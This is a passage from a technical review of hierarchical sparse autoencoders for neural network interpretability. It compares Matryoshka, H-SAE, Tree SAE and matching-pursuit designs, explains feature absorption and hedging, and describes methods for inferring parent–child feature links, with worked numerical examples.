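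More data can reduce the influence of these settings, but not where two sets of topics fit equally well. In the sport example, the model can draw half of each tennis article from the general topic, or all of it from a "tennis" topic that includes "athlete". The choice depends on the prior, including a setting for how many general words a document is likely to contain. The topic trees that Jenatton and colleagues learned with the tree norm have the same weakness.

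*Sparse autoencoders are topic models* (2025) connects this literature to SAEs. It extends latent Dirichlet allocation to embedding vectors and derives the SAE objective by seeking the most probable solution under that model. Its method merges the learned atoms into any number of topics without retraining. The derivation clarifies what an SAE assumes but provides no anchors. Whether "sport" is one topic or several also depends on how many topics the user requests.

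### Checking the conditions on activations

The recoverable hierarchies have observations that isolate each variable, either individually or through the intersection of several groups. The tree shape can't replace these observations. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024) notes that many methods for hidden variables depend on strong conditions. The conditions are not equally plausible for a network's activations:

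| Condition | Plausibility for activations | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The activation vector preserves each feature | Plausible for features the model uses | Train a probe on labeled tokens |
| Coefficients are non-Gaussian | Very plausible, since most are zero | Examine their distribution |
| Some entries respond to "dog" but not to its breeds | Unlikely for raw entries | Compare each entry across breeds and with non-dogs |
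| Every combination of features occurs | False under a strict parent–child rule | Count combinations on labeled tokens |
| The parent's share varies | Plausible | Look for dogs without a breed, and for varying strengths |

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, provide some theoretical support for the first condition. They assume that discrete concepts generate text, without restricting how the concepts depend on one another. If the text nearly determines the concepts, and some further conditions hold, a language model's final activation vector is approximately

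A ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithms of the probabilities of all concept combinations given the text x. The matrix A can mix these values in every entry. The information may therefore be present even if no single entry isolates a concept.

The model's predicted words may be better candidates for anchors than the entries of its activation vector. The word "leash", for instance, might become more likely after any mention of a dog, regardless of breed. Let w be the vector whose dot product with the final activation vector gives the score of "leash" minus that of an unrelated word, since only differences in score affect the probabilities. If the true "labrador" direction c₁ has no effect on this difference, then w·c₁ = 0. For a learned atom c₁ + tp,

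w·(c₁ + tp) / (w·p) = t,

so the ratio reveals how much of the parent the child atom contains.

A researcher can compute a ratio from any word, whether or not it is a true anchor, and so should compare several. If "leash", "kennel" and "bark" all give a ratio near 0.3, they support the same correction. If the ratios differ widely, at least some of the words also depend on the breed. Agreement does not prove that the words are anchors, because labradors could affect all three in the same proportion as dogs in general do.

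Tetrad conditions also need care, because they can hold for features that don't share a single linear parent. Take four breeds that never occur together, with probabilities p₁ to p₄. The covariance of any two breed indicators is −pᵢpⱼ, so the three products of covariances that the tetrad conditions compare are equal, as they would be with one hidden parent. But a single linear parent can't produce these negative covariances. If the parent has unit variance and its children have loadings bᵢ, the product of the covariances among three children is (b₁b₂b₃)², which can't be negative, whereas for three of the breeds the product is negative. Features that can occur together, such as barking, fur and a leash, are better suited to this test.

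The size of a violation matters more than its statistical significance. With a million independent tokens, the rank test on two pairs of variables would detect an extra correlation as small as about 0.002 at the 5% level. Real activations will almost never satisfy a rank condition that precisely, and neighboring tokens are not independent. It is more useful to check whether the extra correlation stays small compared with the main one, and whether the same grouping appears in texts not used to find it.

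## Training nested and tree-shaped sparse autoencoders

Most hierarchical SAEs build the hierarchy into the training loss, the encoder or both, instead of using a tree norm or a probabilistic prior. Some only order latents from general to specific, while others give each latent a parent.

### Reconstruction from the first latents alone

The Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require several initial segments of the list to reconstruct the input alone. The loss is

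Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖², with x̂_m = b + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m,

plus a small term that revives inactive latents. The sum runs over a few prefix sizes m, the largest of which is the whole dictionary. The encoder computes a single code f, and each term uses only its first m entries. An ordinary SAE has only the last term.

In the dog example, suppose the first prefix contains only the "dog" latent and the second contains all three latents. With all three, both the intended and the absorbed dictionary reconstruct every token exactly. With only the first, the intended dictionary represents a labrador as p, leaving an error of 1. In the absorbed dictionary, the "dog" latent is inactive on labradors, so the error is 2. If 5% of tokens are about labradors and 5% about poodles, the average inner error is 0.1 for the intended dictionary and 0.2 for the absorbed one. The absorbed dictionary uses 0.1 fewer active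 atoms per token, but its total loss is lower only if the penalty per active atom exceeds 1. At that penalty, activating an intended child atom would add more to the loss than it removes.

The inner loss also limits partial absorption. If the child atom points along c₁ + tp and the full reconstruction stays exact, the "dog" coefficient for a labrador is 1 − t and the inner error is 1 + t². With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 on the full code, the best t is about 0.05, compared with 1 without the inner loss.

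For a given parent atom, the inner error is lowest when the parent's coefficient equals the component of x along that atom. This leaves the child to reconstruct only the part of x orthogonal to the parent, so the inner loss pushes the dictionary toward making each child atom orthogonal to its parent, whatever the child's true direction.

Bussmann's team first tested the Matryoshka SAE on an artificial tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary SAE, parent latents became inactive whenever a child feature was present, but they stayed active in the Matryoshka SAE, whose atoms matched the true directions with only small errors.

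For Gemma-2-2B, the team trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens at layer 12, using prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The baseline was an ordinary SAE with the same BatchTopK rule, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so that the number of active latents can vary between tokens. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

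| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer, but most measures improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Other designs often got worse on these measures as they grew. The method therefore removes much of the conflict that the first-letter study found between enlarging the dictionary and avoiding absorption.

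The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker where the true features are known independently. Bussmann and colleagues compared latents with known properties of the board in models trained only on board games such as chess. The Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs when few latents were active and slightly worse when many were. The team suspects that the model's small activation vectors, which have 512 entries, caused the decline.

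### An order without parents

A Matryoshka SAE does not organize its latents into a tree. A latent in the third group may specialize one latent from the first group, several, or none, and nothing in the model records which. It may also be active when all its plausible parents are inactive.

The loss also doesn't distinguish latents within a group. If "animal" and "dog" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every term of the loss includes both or neither, so "dog" can absorb "animal" as in an ordinary SAE. To prevent this, at least one prefix boundary must separate each parent from its child, and five prefixes have only four boundaries.

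When Bussmann and colleagues used ten groups instead of five, absorption fell slightly, but the language model performed much worse when given the reconstructions, and the latents were harder to interpret. With three groups, the results were closer to those of an ordinary SAE.

The user might choose group sizes that match a known taxonomy. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for photographs of living things, using sizes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. To measure how specific a latent is, the paper takes the 16 images that activate it most and finds the depth in the taxonomy of the most specific category that each pair shares. Latents in later groups were more specific on average, but these averages do not show that the 16 latents meant for phyla represent phyla.

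*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses a different method with the same name, which nests the sets of active latents instead of the dictionary. The method reconstructs each input several times from its k most active latents, with k rising in powers of two, and adds up the errors. Any latent can be the most active one for some input, so the dictionary has no fixed order.

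This version does not protect against absorption and may encourage it. If one of the losses keeps a single latent, the absorbed dictionary reconstructs a labrador exactly, while the intended one leaves an error of 1. For larger k, the same applies to inputs that combine several families. The method reconstructs CLIP's vectors very well, but partly because it uses so many latents. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that 75% of latents are inactive on an average image when all losses have equal weight. That dictionary has eight latents for each dimension of the vector, so about two per dimension are active.

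Nesting the dictionary also doesn't guarantee that different training runs will find the same features, as Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. To address this, they train repeatedly. After each run, they keep the smallest set of general latents that accounts for 90% of the estimated effect on the language model's predictions, and freeze those latents' encoder directions for the next run. After seven cycles, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. This shows that they remained useful, but not that independent runs would rediscover them, because each run inherited their directions from the one before.

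### Hedging in narrow levels

The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is itself a small SAE, with far fewer latents than the model has features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that such an SAE mixes part of a missing feature into its existing latents, an effect called hedging. Unlike absorption, hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks.

Their simplest example has one latent and two orthogonal features of length 1. The parent is present in 25% of samples, and the child in 20% of those, or 5% overall. For a single atom d of length 1, the best coefficient is dᵀx and the remaining error is ‖x‖² − (dᵀx)². The best atom therefore maximizes the average of (dᵀx)², which makes it the top eigenvector of the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. In the order parent, child, this matrix is

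[[0.25, 0.05], [0.05, 0.05]].

If we write the eigenvector as (1, r), then r² + 4r − 1 = 0, so r = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.24. The hedged atom has an average error of 0.038, compared with 0.05 for the clean parent. In the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained, the child's share was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder.

A real SAE also learns a constant offset, so the covariance matrix replaces the second-moment matrix and the ratio becomes 0.25. This also explains why the latent did not include the second feature when the two features were independent, since their covariance is zero. The offset instead absorbed the second feature at its average strength, 0.2.

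A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove hedging in a hierarchy. The child feature occurs only when the parent's latent is already active, so mixing the child into that latent does not make it activate more often. If the child can also occur alone but is more common with the parent, a strong enough penalty does help, because the mixed latent would activate more often than an unmixed one. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative component of the missing feature, and the penalty again has no effect.

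The ratio depends on how often the child is present when the parent is. Without an offset, it is about 0.05 for a child present in 5% of the parent's cases and 0.62 for one present in half of them. If "starts with S" had 4,000 equally common words as children, together they would add a component of length only 0.016 to the parent atom. Hedging therefore does little damage in the first-letter hierarchy, so the low absorption rate of Matryoshka SAEs on that task does not show that their general latents are clean elsewhere.

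Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs trained on language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly represented features, their atoms should change along the directions of the new latents. The researchers subtracted the change expected along 64 random directions. Hedging was far stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested.

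In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which links pages to style sheets and other files. The old latent looks like a parent feature that had included part of its child's direction until the child got its own latent.

### Weighting the levels

Absorption gives the parent's encoder a negative component along the child, which switches the parent off. Hedging gives it a positive one. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiply the loss of each prefix by its own weight β_m, so that the two effects can cancel:

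Σ_m β_m ‖x − x̂_m‖².

Equal weights give the usual Matryoshka SAE, and a weight of zero on every inner prefix gives an ordinary SAE. In a test with one parent feature and three child features, each child was present in 15% of the cases where the parent was present. The SAE showed feature absorption at β = 0 and feature hedging when only the inner loss trained the parent. At β = 0.25, it recovered the features almost perfectly.

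On Gemma-2-2B, the team used five prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents and set each prefix's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's. With ten runs per setting, a multiple of about 0.75 did better than either extreme on three kinds of test: how many latents a concept needs, how well a few latents predict a label, and whether removing a concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier. Absorption remained low. Higher multiples did better on a related test, which removes a misleading association such as that between nurses and women, and the team could not explain why.

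This is compatible with the results of Bussmann and colleagues, although they tried lower weights on the inner prefixes and recommended equal ones. They made each weight proportional to the number of latents the prefix adds. With their standard five groups, this would make the innermost weight about 6% of the outermost, compared with 32% for a multiple of 0.75. Their variant would therefore be much closer to an ordinary SAE, and it did show more absorption. They also judged it partly by how well it removed misleading associations, and Chanin and colleagues likewise found that higher inner weights work better for this. Together, the two sets of results suggest moderate inner weights.

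The user still has to choose the weight using evidence other than the loss. Chanin and colleagues could compare the latents with the true features in their artificial test, but for a language model the user has to rely on benchmarks. They also show that a single weight per level cannot always balance every family.

### Sub-dictionaries behind a parent

The hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, has explicit parents. Its top level is an ordinary TopK SAE, and each top-level latent has a small dictionary of its own. For a given input:

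1. The top-level encoder selects k parents, 32 in the experiments.
2. For each selected parent, a learned matrix maps the input to a space of four or eight dimensions.
3. A small encoder in that space selects one of the parent's 16 or 64 children.
4. A second matrix maps the child's contribution back, and the decoder adds it to the parent's.

The encoder processes only the children of active parents, so a child cannot be active without its parent. This also saves computation. With 16,384 parents, 16 children per parent and activation vectors of 2,000 entries, the design adds 262,144 children but increases the encoder's multiplications by less than 2%.

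Like any parent–child rule, the gate does not determine how much of the parent's direction a child contains. The loss computed on the top level alone determines this, as the inner loss does in a Matryoshka SAE. Its weight is only 0.1, but that is enough to favor children orthogonal to their parent when the other terms hardly depend on t.

The team trained the H-SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, computed from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed them much better than a TopK SAE with as many latents as the H-SAE has at its top level. However, the H-SAE can activate up to 64 latents, 32 parents and one child of each, so part of the gain may come from allowing more active latents. The H-SAE also had less absorption, and its latents were more consistent across languages. When the team compared the eight most active latents on the last token of a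 sentence and its translation, the number that appeared in only one of the two sets was 14% to 20% lower than for the TopK SAE, depending on the pair of languages. The paper doesn't compare the H-SAE with a Matryoshka SAE.

Fixed sub-dictionaries suit some families of features better than others. Allowing only one active child per parent works for dog breeds but not for topics that occur together. The small encoder also selects a child when a dog's breed isn't among the children, although the team observed that irrelevant children usually had weak activations. A sub-dictionary of 16 latents is also far too small for the words that start with S, so latents for most of those words would have to be at the top level, where they could still absorb the first-letter latent.

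*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends the H-SAE to more levels and lets each parent have several active children. The resulting design, HiSAE, can in principle be extended to any depth, but the paper tests it with only two levels. Its inputs were vectors from image classifiers trained on labels for broad concepts, rather than activations from language models. On artificial kitchen scenes, the goal was to discover ingredients such as apples, and then variants such as red apples.

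A classifier trained on the discovered concepts reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These averages are optimistic because Hill and colleagues counted only concepts that matched a known label with a score above 0.7. HiSAE uses the H-SAE's gate, but its loss is only the full reconstruction error, so it lacks the H-SAE's term that discourages a child from taking over its parent's direction.

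### Learning which latent is the parent

In the H-SAE, every parent has the same number of children. *Tree SAE* instead reassigns children during training. It arranges the latents in layers and attaches each to a parent in an earlier layer or to an imaginary root, which is always active. It combines three mechanisms:

- **A gate.** A latent's activation becomes zero if its parent is inactive. The rule applies at every layer, so each support is a rooted subtree.
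- **A layered loss.** The first layer must reconstruct the input alone, then the first two together, and so on. This is the Matryoshka loss with layers as groups.
- **Reallocation.** The method periodically moves inactive children to parents that seem to need more of them.

To decide where children should go, the method adds up the reconstruction error on all inputs that activate each parent. It then assigns children one at a time, each to the parent with the largest error divided by its number of children, counting the new one. The D'Hondt method allocates seats in elections in the same way. If three parents have errors of 12, 5 and 2 and there are four children, the first parent gets three children, the second gets one and the third gets none.

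The rule moves only latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. A parent receives a child because the parent is common or reconstructs poorly, and the child then learns what to represent during training. A working latent stays under its current parent even if it would fit better under another. Halfway through training, the remaining inactive latents move to the root, where no gate restricts them.

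Reallocation reduces the number of unused latents. In a four-layer tree trained with it, almost no latents were unused from step 40,000 onward, whereas 8% of one layer remained unused without it. Yet the paper lists having more unused latents than other SAEs as a limitation. It attributes them to the rigid structure and suggests a softer gate. A hard gate also has zero gradient, so when a parent is wrongly inactive, the error from the missing child doesn't push the parent to activate.

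The main experiments trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and they reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Their atoms were slightly more similar to one another than those of Matryoshka SAEs. The Tree SAE also had substantially more valid parent–child pairs, by the paper's own criterion. Because the layered loss alone gives a Matryoshka SAE low absorption, the Tree SAE's main additions are the explicit tree and the better reconstruction.

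In the two-layer version with 32 active latents, the team allowed 26 in the first layer and 6 in the second, which holds the children, to match the averages in a Matryoshka SAE. The second layer had three quarters of all the latents but less than a fifth of the active ones. Siblings were active together in less than 3% of cases, although the loss has no term that makes them mutually exclusive.

### Choosing latents one at a time

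Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change only the encoder. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, a greedy method from signal processing. It starts with the input as the residual, then repeatedly finds the atom with the largest inner product with the residual and subtracts that atom's contribution. After each subtraction, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just used, so the next atom tends to represent something new, as a child orthogonal to its parent would.

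The design has no parents, gate or fixed order. It also requires more computation. If the encoder recomputes every inner product, 32 steps take 32 times as many multiplications as an ordinary encoder. But each extra step can only lower the reconstruction error, so the user can change the number of active latents after training. A TopK SAE may get worse when that number differs from the one used in training.

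Costa and colleagues tested the MP-SAE on an artificial tree with 11 top-level features, three of which had three children each. Parents and children were orthogonal, while siblings could be correlated. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents into their children. The Matryoshka SAE separated parents from children but gave siblings negative correlations that the true features did not have. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations, as long as the siblings were not too strongly correlated.

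Hedging may explain the Matryoshka SAE's error. In the dog example, the best single atom is p + 0.28c₁ + 0.28c₂. If this atom has a coefficient of 1 for a labrador, the labrador atom must supply 0.72c₁ − 0.28c₂. Likewise, the poodle atom must supply 0.72c₂ − 0.28c₁. The two child atoms then have a cosine of −0.68, even though c₁ and c₂ are orthogonal. This calculation assumes the extreme case, in which the inner loss alone determines the parent atom.

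On GPT-2 small, *Tree SAE* found nearly the opposite ranking. MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the designs but did significantly worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. Their latents were also harder to interpret.

The greedy encoder may be the reason. Suppose the dictionary contains the "dog" atom p and the absorbed atom (p + c₁)/√2. A labrador, p + c₁, has an inner product of 1 with the "dog" atom and 1.41 with the absorbed atom. The encoder picks the absorbed atom, which leaves a residual of zero, so "dog" stays inactive. In the artificial data, the strengths of parent and child varied independently, so one atom could rarely represent both exactly. The levels were also orthogonal, which suits the encoder. The MP-SAE's success on this data shows that it works when its assumptions hold, but the GPT-2 results are better evidence about language models. Costa and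 colleagues present the design as a tool for one kind of structure, not as a superior SAE, and their main experiments on real networks used vision and vision-language models.

### What each design fixes in advance

All these designs learn which feature each latent represents, but they differ in how much of the hierarchy the user or the architecture sets before training:

| Design | Fixed before training | Parent of a latent | Child requires active parent | General latents must reconstruct alone |
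|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Order and group sizes | None | No | Yes |
| Matryoshka SAE with rebalanced loss | Order, group sizes and a weight per group | None | No | Yes, to a chosen degree |
| Nested sparsity levels | Numbers of latents to keep | None | No | No |
| H-SAE | Two levels, children per parent, one active child per parent | Fixed | Yes | Yes, with a weight of 0.1 |
| HiSAE | Number of levels, children per parent, active children per parent | Fixed | Yes | No |
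| Tree SAE | Number and size of layers, active latents per layer | Assigned during training | Yes | Yes |
| MP-SAE | Maximum number of steps | None | No | No |

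## Reading a hierarchy off a flat dictionary

A researcher can train an SAE without a built-in tree and infer the parent–child links afterward from the latents' activations or decoder directions. This also works for a Matryoshka SAE, which orders its latents but doesn't assign them parents.

### Conditional activation

The simplest procedure measures how often one latent is active when another is, and makes the first a parent of the second if that share exceeds a threshold. *Tree SAE* calls this condition activation coverage. With the intended atoms and the earlier proportions, "dog" is active on all labrador tokens, but "labrador" is active on only 25% of dog tokens, so "dog" becomes a parent of "labrador".

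Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, weight each case by the child's activation, so their measure is the share of the child's total activation that falls on inputs where the parent is also active. They applied it to a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on vectors for small patches of images. With whole images, "field" might become a parent of "cow" just because cows are often photographed in fields. The team set the threshold at 0.75, the lowest value that seemed to avoid spurious children. The direction of the link matched a language model's judgment in 300 of the 376 pairs where the model found a clear one.

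The links also help label latents. The atom for "baked potato" contained only what that feature adds to its parents, so its closest label was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Adding the parents' atoms to it gave the right label.

Grandien and colleagues use the same measure to build a directed acyclic graph:

1. Compute activations on 500,000 images and discard latents that are active on fewer than 20.
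2. Link a parent to a child if the measure is at least 0.9.
3. Remove top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, along with any descendants that no remaining top-level latent leads to.
4. Remove latents whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary, since these are often noisy and always active.
5. Apply a transitive reduction, which deletes the link from "animal" to "labrador" if a path through "dog" already connects them.

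The thresholding can create loops when two latents are nearly always active together. The pruning can remove real parents, such as a "starts with S" latent in a dictionary with latents for thousands of words.

Readers may mistake a path in the transitive reduction for an implication between the features at its ends. Suppose "dog" is active on 90% of labrador tokens, and "animal" is active on 90% of "dog" tokens. If labradors account for less than a tenth of the "dog" tokens, "animal" could be inactive on every labrador token, yet the graph would still show "animal" as an ancestor of "labrador".

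Absorption causes a more serious error. When the "labrador" atom absorbs the "dog" feature, "dog" is inactive on every labrador token, so the conditional activation of "dog" given "labrador" is 0 and the true link disappears at any positive threshold. If "animal" is still active on all animals, "labrador" becomes a direct child of "animal", beside "dog" instead of below it.

Weighting by activation can make partial absorption look worse. Suppose "labrador" has an activation of 5 on five tokens where "dog" is inactive, and 1 on five tokens where "dog" is active. The unweighted share of "labrador" tokens where "dog" is also active is 0.5, but the weighted share is 5/30, or 0.17.

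### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Masked cosine similarity accounts for how strongly both latents activate. The original version computes the cosine similarity between two latents' activations twice, once on the tokens where the first is active and once on the tokens where the second is active, and keeps the larger value. Bussmann and colleagues use only the tokens where the candidate child is active, which gives the measure a direction. They also multiply it by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's, and require a result above 0.6.

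If activations count only as 1 or 0 and the ratio is left out, the directed measure is the square root of the conditional activation. A threshold of 0.6 then corresponds to a conditional activation of just 0.36. This binary variant worked best of the four that *Tree SAE* compared.

Bussmann's team applied their measure across SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents, trained on a small language model of children's stories. They started from a latent in one SAE, found its children in the next larger one, and repeated the search from there. When a latent had several possible parents, they kept the most similar one to simplify the display.

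In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The corresponding latent in the SAE with 1,000 latents was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. Conditional activation within the larger SAE would miss the links between the female-word latent and the two name latents, but comparing the larger SAE with the smaller one can recover them.

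The resulting tree is harder to interpret as a hierarchy of features. For example, the female-words latent with gaps can appear as a child of the earlier latent, although both represent the same feature. The number of levels also depends on how many SAEs the researcher trained, and the smallest SAEs are the most prone to hedging.

### Clusters of decoder directions

Decoder directions can reveal a link between features that no longer shows in their activations. In the absorbed dictionary, the "dog" atom has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the two breed atoms, so linking atoms with a cosine above 0.7 puts all three in one cluster. The intended atoms are orthogonal, so clustering finds no link between them, although conditional activation does.

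Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a cluster does not show which atom is the parent. Comparing SAEs of different sizes can suggest the parent-child direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) link a latent in a smaller SAE to one in a larger SAE when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected set as a group.

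To help choose the threshold, they added latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so they carried new information. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. They used a threshold of 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs, so a value chosen for one set of SAEs may not suit another. Some latents in the larger SAE were similar to several in the smaller one, which a tree cannot represent.

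*HiPACE* provides evidence that directions shared by a family affect the language model's output. Adding such a direction to the model's activations raised the scores of words for the parent category, and subtracting it lowered them. Random directions had no such effect. But the families came from WordNet, so the experiment does not show that clustering would find them.

### Meta-SAEs

A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, with each direction as a data point. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. An "Einstein" latent, for example, decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The meta-SAE's latents resembled latents in smaller SAEs.

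A meta-SAE can recover a direction that absorption has spread over several atoms. With one latent and no offset, its best direction for the three absorbed dog atoms is p + 0.28c₁ + 0.28c₂. This has a cosine of 0.93 with the "dog" direction p but includes some of each breed, so hedging occurs again at this level.

The meta-SAE has to be smaller than the original dictionary, because with three latents it could copy the three absorbed atoms and use one latent for each. Bussmann and colleagues gave their meta-SAEs a quarter as many latents as the original SAE, with four active on average. For their largest dictionaries, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in an ordinary SAE's decoder directions and 42% in a Matryoshka SAE's, which suggests that Matryoshka atoms share less information.

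The components that a meta-SAE finds are not necessarily parents. For an "Einstein" feature, "scientist" is a plausible parent because Einstein was a scientist, but "Germany" is only an association. The method can assign several components to one atom, but a researcher still has to check which of them the feature implies.

### When coverage finds the wrong parent

*Tree SAE* argues that activation coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent–child link. In one of its examples, a latent was active on 20% of test tokens and had no discernible meaning. Most of the less frequent, interpretable latents had perfect coverage with it, so it looked like their parent. Removing latents with too many children would handle this case.

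It would not help with a second example, a "time" latent that was active mainly on words such as "today" and "morning". Coverage gave this latent two sensible children and a third that was active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The "time" latent was only weakly active on these words, but coverage counts any activation above zero. A higher cutoff would remove this link, but it could also remove true parents weakened by partial absorption.

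Both examples come from Tree SAEs, whose gate gives every assigned child perfect coverage regardless of its meaning. But the paper also found an unrelated pair with a coverage of 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no gate.

The proposed remedy is a reconstruction criterion. Let d_p and d_c be the parent's and child's decoder directions, and d* the true direction of the child's concept, all with length 1. The score is

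min(d*·d_c, d*·d_p),

so it is high only if both atoms help to represent the child's concept. In practice, the paper requires both to be among the five atoms most closely aligned with d*. The political latent's score with "time" was much lower than the scores of the two sensible children.

The reconstruction criterion does not replace coverage, because on its own it can favor the wrong parent. For a latent that represents "Monday", it would have favored an atom for numerical prefixes, active on "Mon" and "Poly", over the "time" atom, since the prefix atom was more closely aligned with d*.

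Since d* is unknown, *Tree SAE* trains a linear probe to separate the tokens that activate the child from all others, and uses the probe's weights as d*. Using the child's encoder direction instead would take less compute, but it can't distinguish valid pairs from invalid ones. The encoder direction is approximately d_c − k d_p, where k is the small cosine between the two decoder directions, so its inner product with d_p is approximately k − k = 0 whether or not the pair is valid.

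A probe can have the same problem, depending on how it is trained. With the earlier proportions, a probe that points from the average of all other tokens to the average labrador token has a cosine of 0.64 with p. A probe that maximizes the margin between labradors and all other tokens points exactly along c₁, because c₁ alone distinguishes labradors from other dogs.

| Measure for "dog" and "labrador" | Intended atoms | Absorbed atoms |
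|---|---|---|
| Conditional activation | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine between the atoms | 0 | 0.71 |
| Reconstruction score, difference of averages | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reconstruction score, maximum margin | 0 | 0 |

A logistic probe can come close to either extreme, depending on how strongly its training penalizes large weights, so a user should test the probe on known parent–child pairs before relying on the score.

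Some pairs that fail the combined test may still be linked. In the table, with the first type of probe, absorption reduces coverage to zero but leaves the reconstruction score unchanged. When a pair has a high reconstruction score but almost no coverage, it is worth checking for absorption before discarding the link.

### Imposing or inferring the hierarchy

Inferring the hierarchy after training prevents a wrong tree from distorting the features. "Guide dog" can also have two parents, and the researcher can change the threshold without retraining the SAE. But the flat penalty still affects the graph. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only links with high conditional activation, but it does not show which true links absorption removed. In one extreme case, Grandien and colleagues obtained an empty graph from an MP-SAE trained on CLIP, probably because its encoder seldom activates similar atoms together.

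Larger flat dictionaries may reduce this problem. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, larger SAEs recover more of the most common features, and large enough ones recover both parents and children. The theory excludes dictionaries in which small sets of atoms are nearly dependent. It also limits the number of active atoms but does not reward using fewer, whereas an L1 penalty keeps rewarding more specific atoms as the dictionary grows.

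The team tested the theory on two text-embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in the SAEs of all five larger sizes. In hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, each level was recovered best at one of the two largest sizes. Some parents became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at even larger sizes.

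This is good evidence that feature splitting need not be permanent. But the results concern embeddings of whole texts and depend on choosing a suitable sparsity level. In Chanin and colleagues' Gemma experiments, absorption increased with dictionary size. Researchers should therefore check that known parent features are active when their child features are before inferring a hierarchy from a large flat SAE.

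Imposing a hierarchy with a gate ensures that the parent is active whenever the child is, but the child may still have no clear meaning. Grandien and colleagues trained an H-SAE on CLIP with 361 parents and 16 children per parent. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to it, and the images that most activated one of them had no evident theme. The team attributes this mainly to the poor quality of the child latents. Requiring the same number of children under every parent may contribute, since some features have few natural subdivisions. The result comes from one configuration trained on images, so other imposed trees may not fail in this way.

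Training a Matryoshka SAE and then inferring a graph from its activations, as in *CFM*, is a practical compromise. The Matryoshka loss protects general features, and the graph can give a feature as many parents as the activations support. If a feature's parent is already known, imposing the link is safer because inference may miss it.

Grandien and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by fixing the top levels of the hierarchy and discovering the rest. The user could reserve top-level latents for broad features such as "animal" and "dog", and require them to reconstruct the input without the breed latents. The breed latents would then be learned without fixed parents and linked by conditional activation. "Labrador" might still fail to activate on black labradors if they have their own latent, but "dog" would be less prone to this problem.

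## Testing whether a learned hierarchy comes from the data

A learned dictionary may show a plausible hierarchy because the data contain one or because the prior imposes one. Reconstruction error can't distinguish these cases, since mixing a child atom with its ancestors leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Better evidence comes from training on artificial data with known features, or from retraining with the prior or the data changed.

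### Data with a known hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a large artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active per data point. The feature directions are nearly orthogonal. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with four levels and four children per parent. Each data point comes from these steps:

1. Draw an initial on or off state for every feature, with weak random correlations.
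2. Switch off every child whose parent is off.
3. If several siblings are still on, keep one at random.
4. Multiply each child's coefficient by its parent's coefficient, divided by that parent's average.

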